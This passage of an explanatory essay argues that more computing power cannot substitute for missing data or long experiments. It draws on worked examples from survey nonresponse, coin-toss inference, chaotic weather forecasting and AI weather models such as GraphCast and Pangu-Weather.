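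This doesn't shorten the single round. If researchers want to know whether a drug keeps people healthy for ten years, a trial with a million patients takes as long as one with a thousand. They might find a blood test that predicts the result after a month, but someone would have to wait ten years at least once to confirm that it does.

### Data that nobody has

More computing can't extract information that the data doesn't contain. Suppose a coin of unknown bias has come up heads seven times in ten. By a standard rule from the mathematician Laplace, the chance of heads on the next toss is (7 + 1)/(10 + 2), or 67 per cent. The coin's true rate could easily be 55 or 80 per cent, and more thought about those ten tosses won't settle it, though a few hundred more tosses would. MIRI concludes that a learner needs some experience, but not necessarily a lot.

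Sometimes even unlimited data of the same kind doesn't help. Dominitz and Manski give the example of surveys that many people don't answer. If a share m of the population never responds, the average for everyone is

(1 − m) × (average of those who respond) + m × (average of those who don't).

The average among people who don't respond is unknown. For a yes-or-no question it could be anything from 0 to 100 per cent, so the range of possible results is as wide as the share of people who didn't respond. American election polls commonly get responses from fewer than 2 per cent of the people they approach. If 2 per cent respond and 55 per cent of those support a candidate, the candidate's true support could be anywhere from 1.1 to 99.1 per cent. Polling a million people instead of a thousand would measure the 55 per cent more precisely but leave that range unchanged.

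A pollster can narrow the range by assuming that people who don't respond differ from those who do by at most five percentage points, which puts the candidate's support between 50.1 and 59.9 per cent. But the pollster can't use computing power to show that the assumption is true. Filling the gaps with artificial data doesn't help either, because generating it also requires an assumption about the missing people.

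Dominitz and Manski see the same problem in medicine, since nobody can observe what would have happened to a patient under a different treatment. Assigning treatments at random solves this in an ideal trial, but in real trials some patients drop out or don't take the drug. Dominitz and Manski see no sign that current AI methods will handle such gaps better than people do. They propose looking for a different kind of data instead, such as official income records for people who skip a survey's questions about income. An AI that was good at finding such records would do better than one that only calculated faster.

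### Weather and the limits of precision

In a chaotic system, small errors grow until they ruin the forecast. Suppose that errors in a weather forecast double every five days, as researchers estimated in 1966, and that the forecast is useful until they reach a certain size. Halving the error in the starting measurements then keeps the forecast useful for five more days. Adding ten days takes measurements four times as precise, and adding a hundred days takes about a million times the precision.

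In the real atmosphere, better measurements would probably extend forecasts by less, because very small errors grow faster than large ones. If the first halving of the starting error added five days, the next two and a half, and so on, even perfect measurements could never add more than ten days. Yudkowsky's speed argument uses the same kind of series, but here it limits how far ahead the computer can forecast. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, cite a 2019 finding that cutting today's starting errors tenfold would extend useful forecasts outside the tropics to about 15 days. If errors doubled every five days regardless of their size, the same improvement would add more than 16 days to the current nine or ten.

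Vonich and Hakim think the limit may lie further out. They used GraphCast, an AI weather model, to work backwards from the weather of 2020 to the starting conditions that would have produced the best forecasts. This reduced the error at ten days by 86 per cent, and the forecasts still had some skill after 33 days. But finding those conditions required data on the later weather, which a forecaster doesn't have. When they gave the same conditions to a different model, Pangu-Weather, the improvement peaked at only 21 per cent, so much of the correction probably compensated for faults in GraphCast.

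AI weather models are also a case of better methods beating more computing power. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that they outperform the best physics-based models on many common measures while using orders of magnitude less computing. They learn from about 40 years of weather records, although an earlier estimate put the data needed at around 10³⁰ years. Sceptics who say that a task needs more data than anyone could collect may badly overestimate how much a good method needs.

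AI weather models do well partly because they leave out detail. Hassanzadeh and colleagues compared versions of Pangu-Weather that advance the forecast in steps of different lengths. Forecasts were useful for 9.3 days with 24-hour steps but for only 2.0 days with one-hour steps, and with the shorter steps small errors grew much faster, more like they do in physics-based models. They argue that a model trained on coarse data learns how small, fast air movements usually affect the large-scale weather, but doesn't learn the rapid growth of errors that those movements cause.

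For the same reason, these models are a poor guide to how far ahead forecasts could ever reach. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) tested four newer ones and found that they still poorly reproduce the rapid early growth of very small errors. GraphCast may make the atmosphere look more predictable than it is, which adds to the doubt about the 33 days.

A planet-sized computer could simulate the weather in far more detail. Halving the spacing of a model's grid in all three dimensions takes about 16 times as much computing, because the time steps must also be halved. With 50 million times today's computing power, forecasters could halve a 20-kilometre grid spacing about six times, to roughly 300 metres. They would then need starting measurements on the same scale, from far more weather stations, balloons and satellites than exist today.
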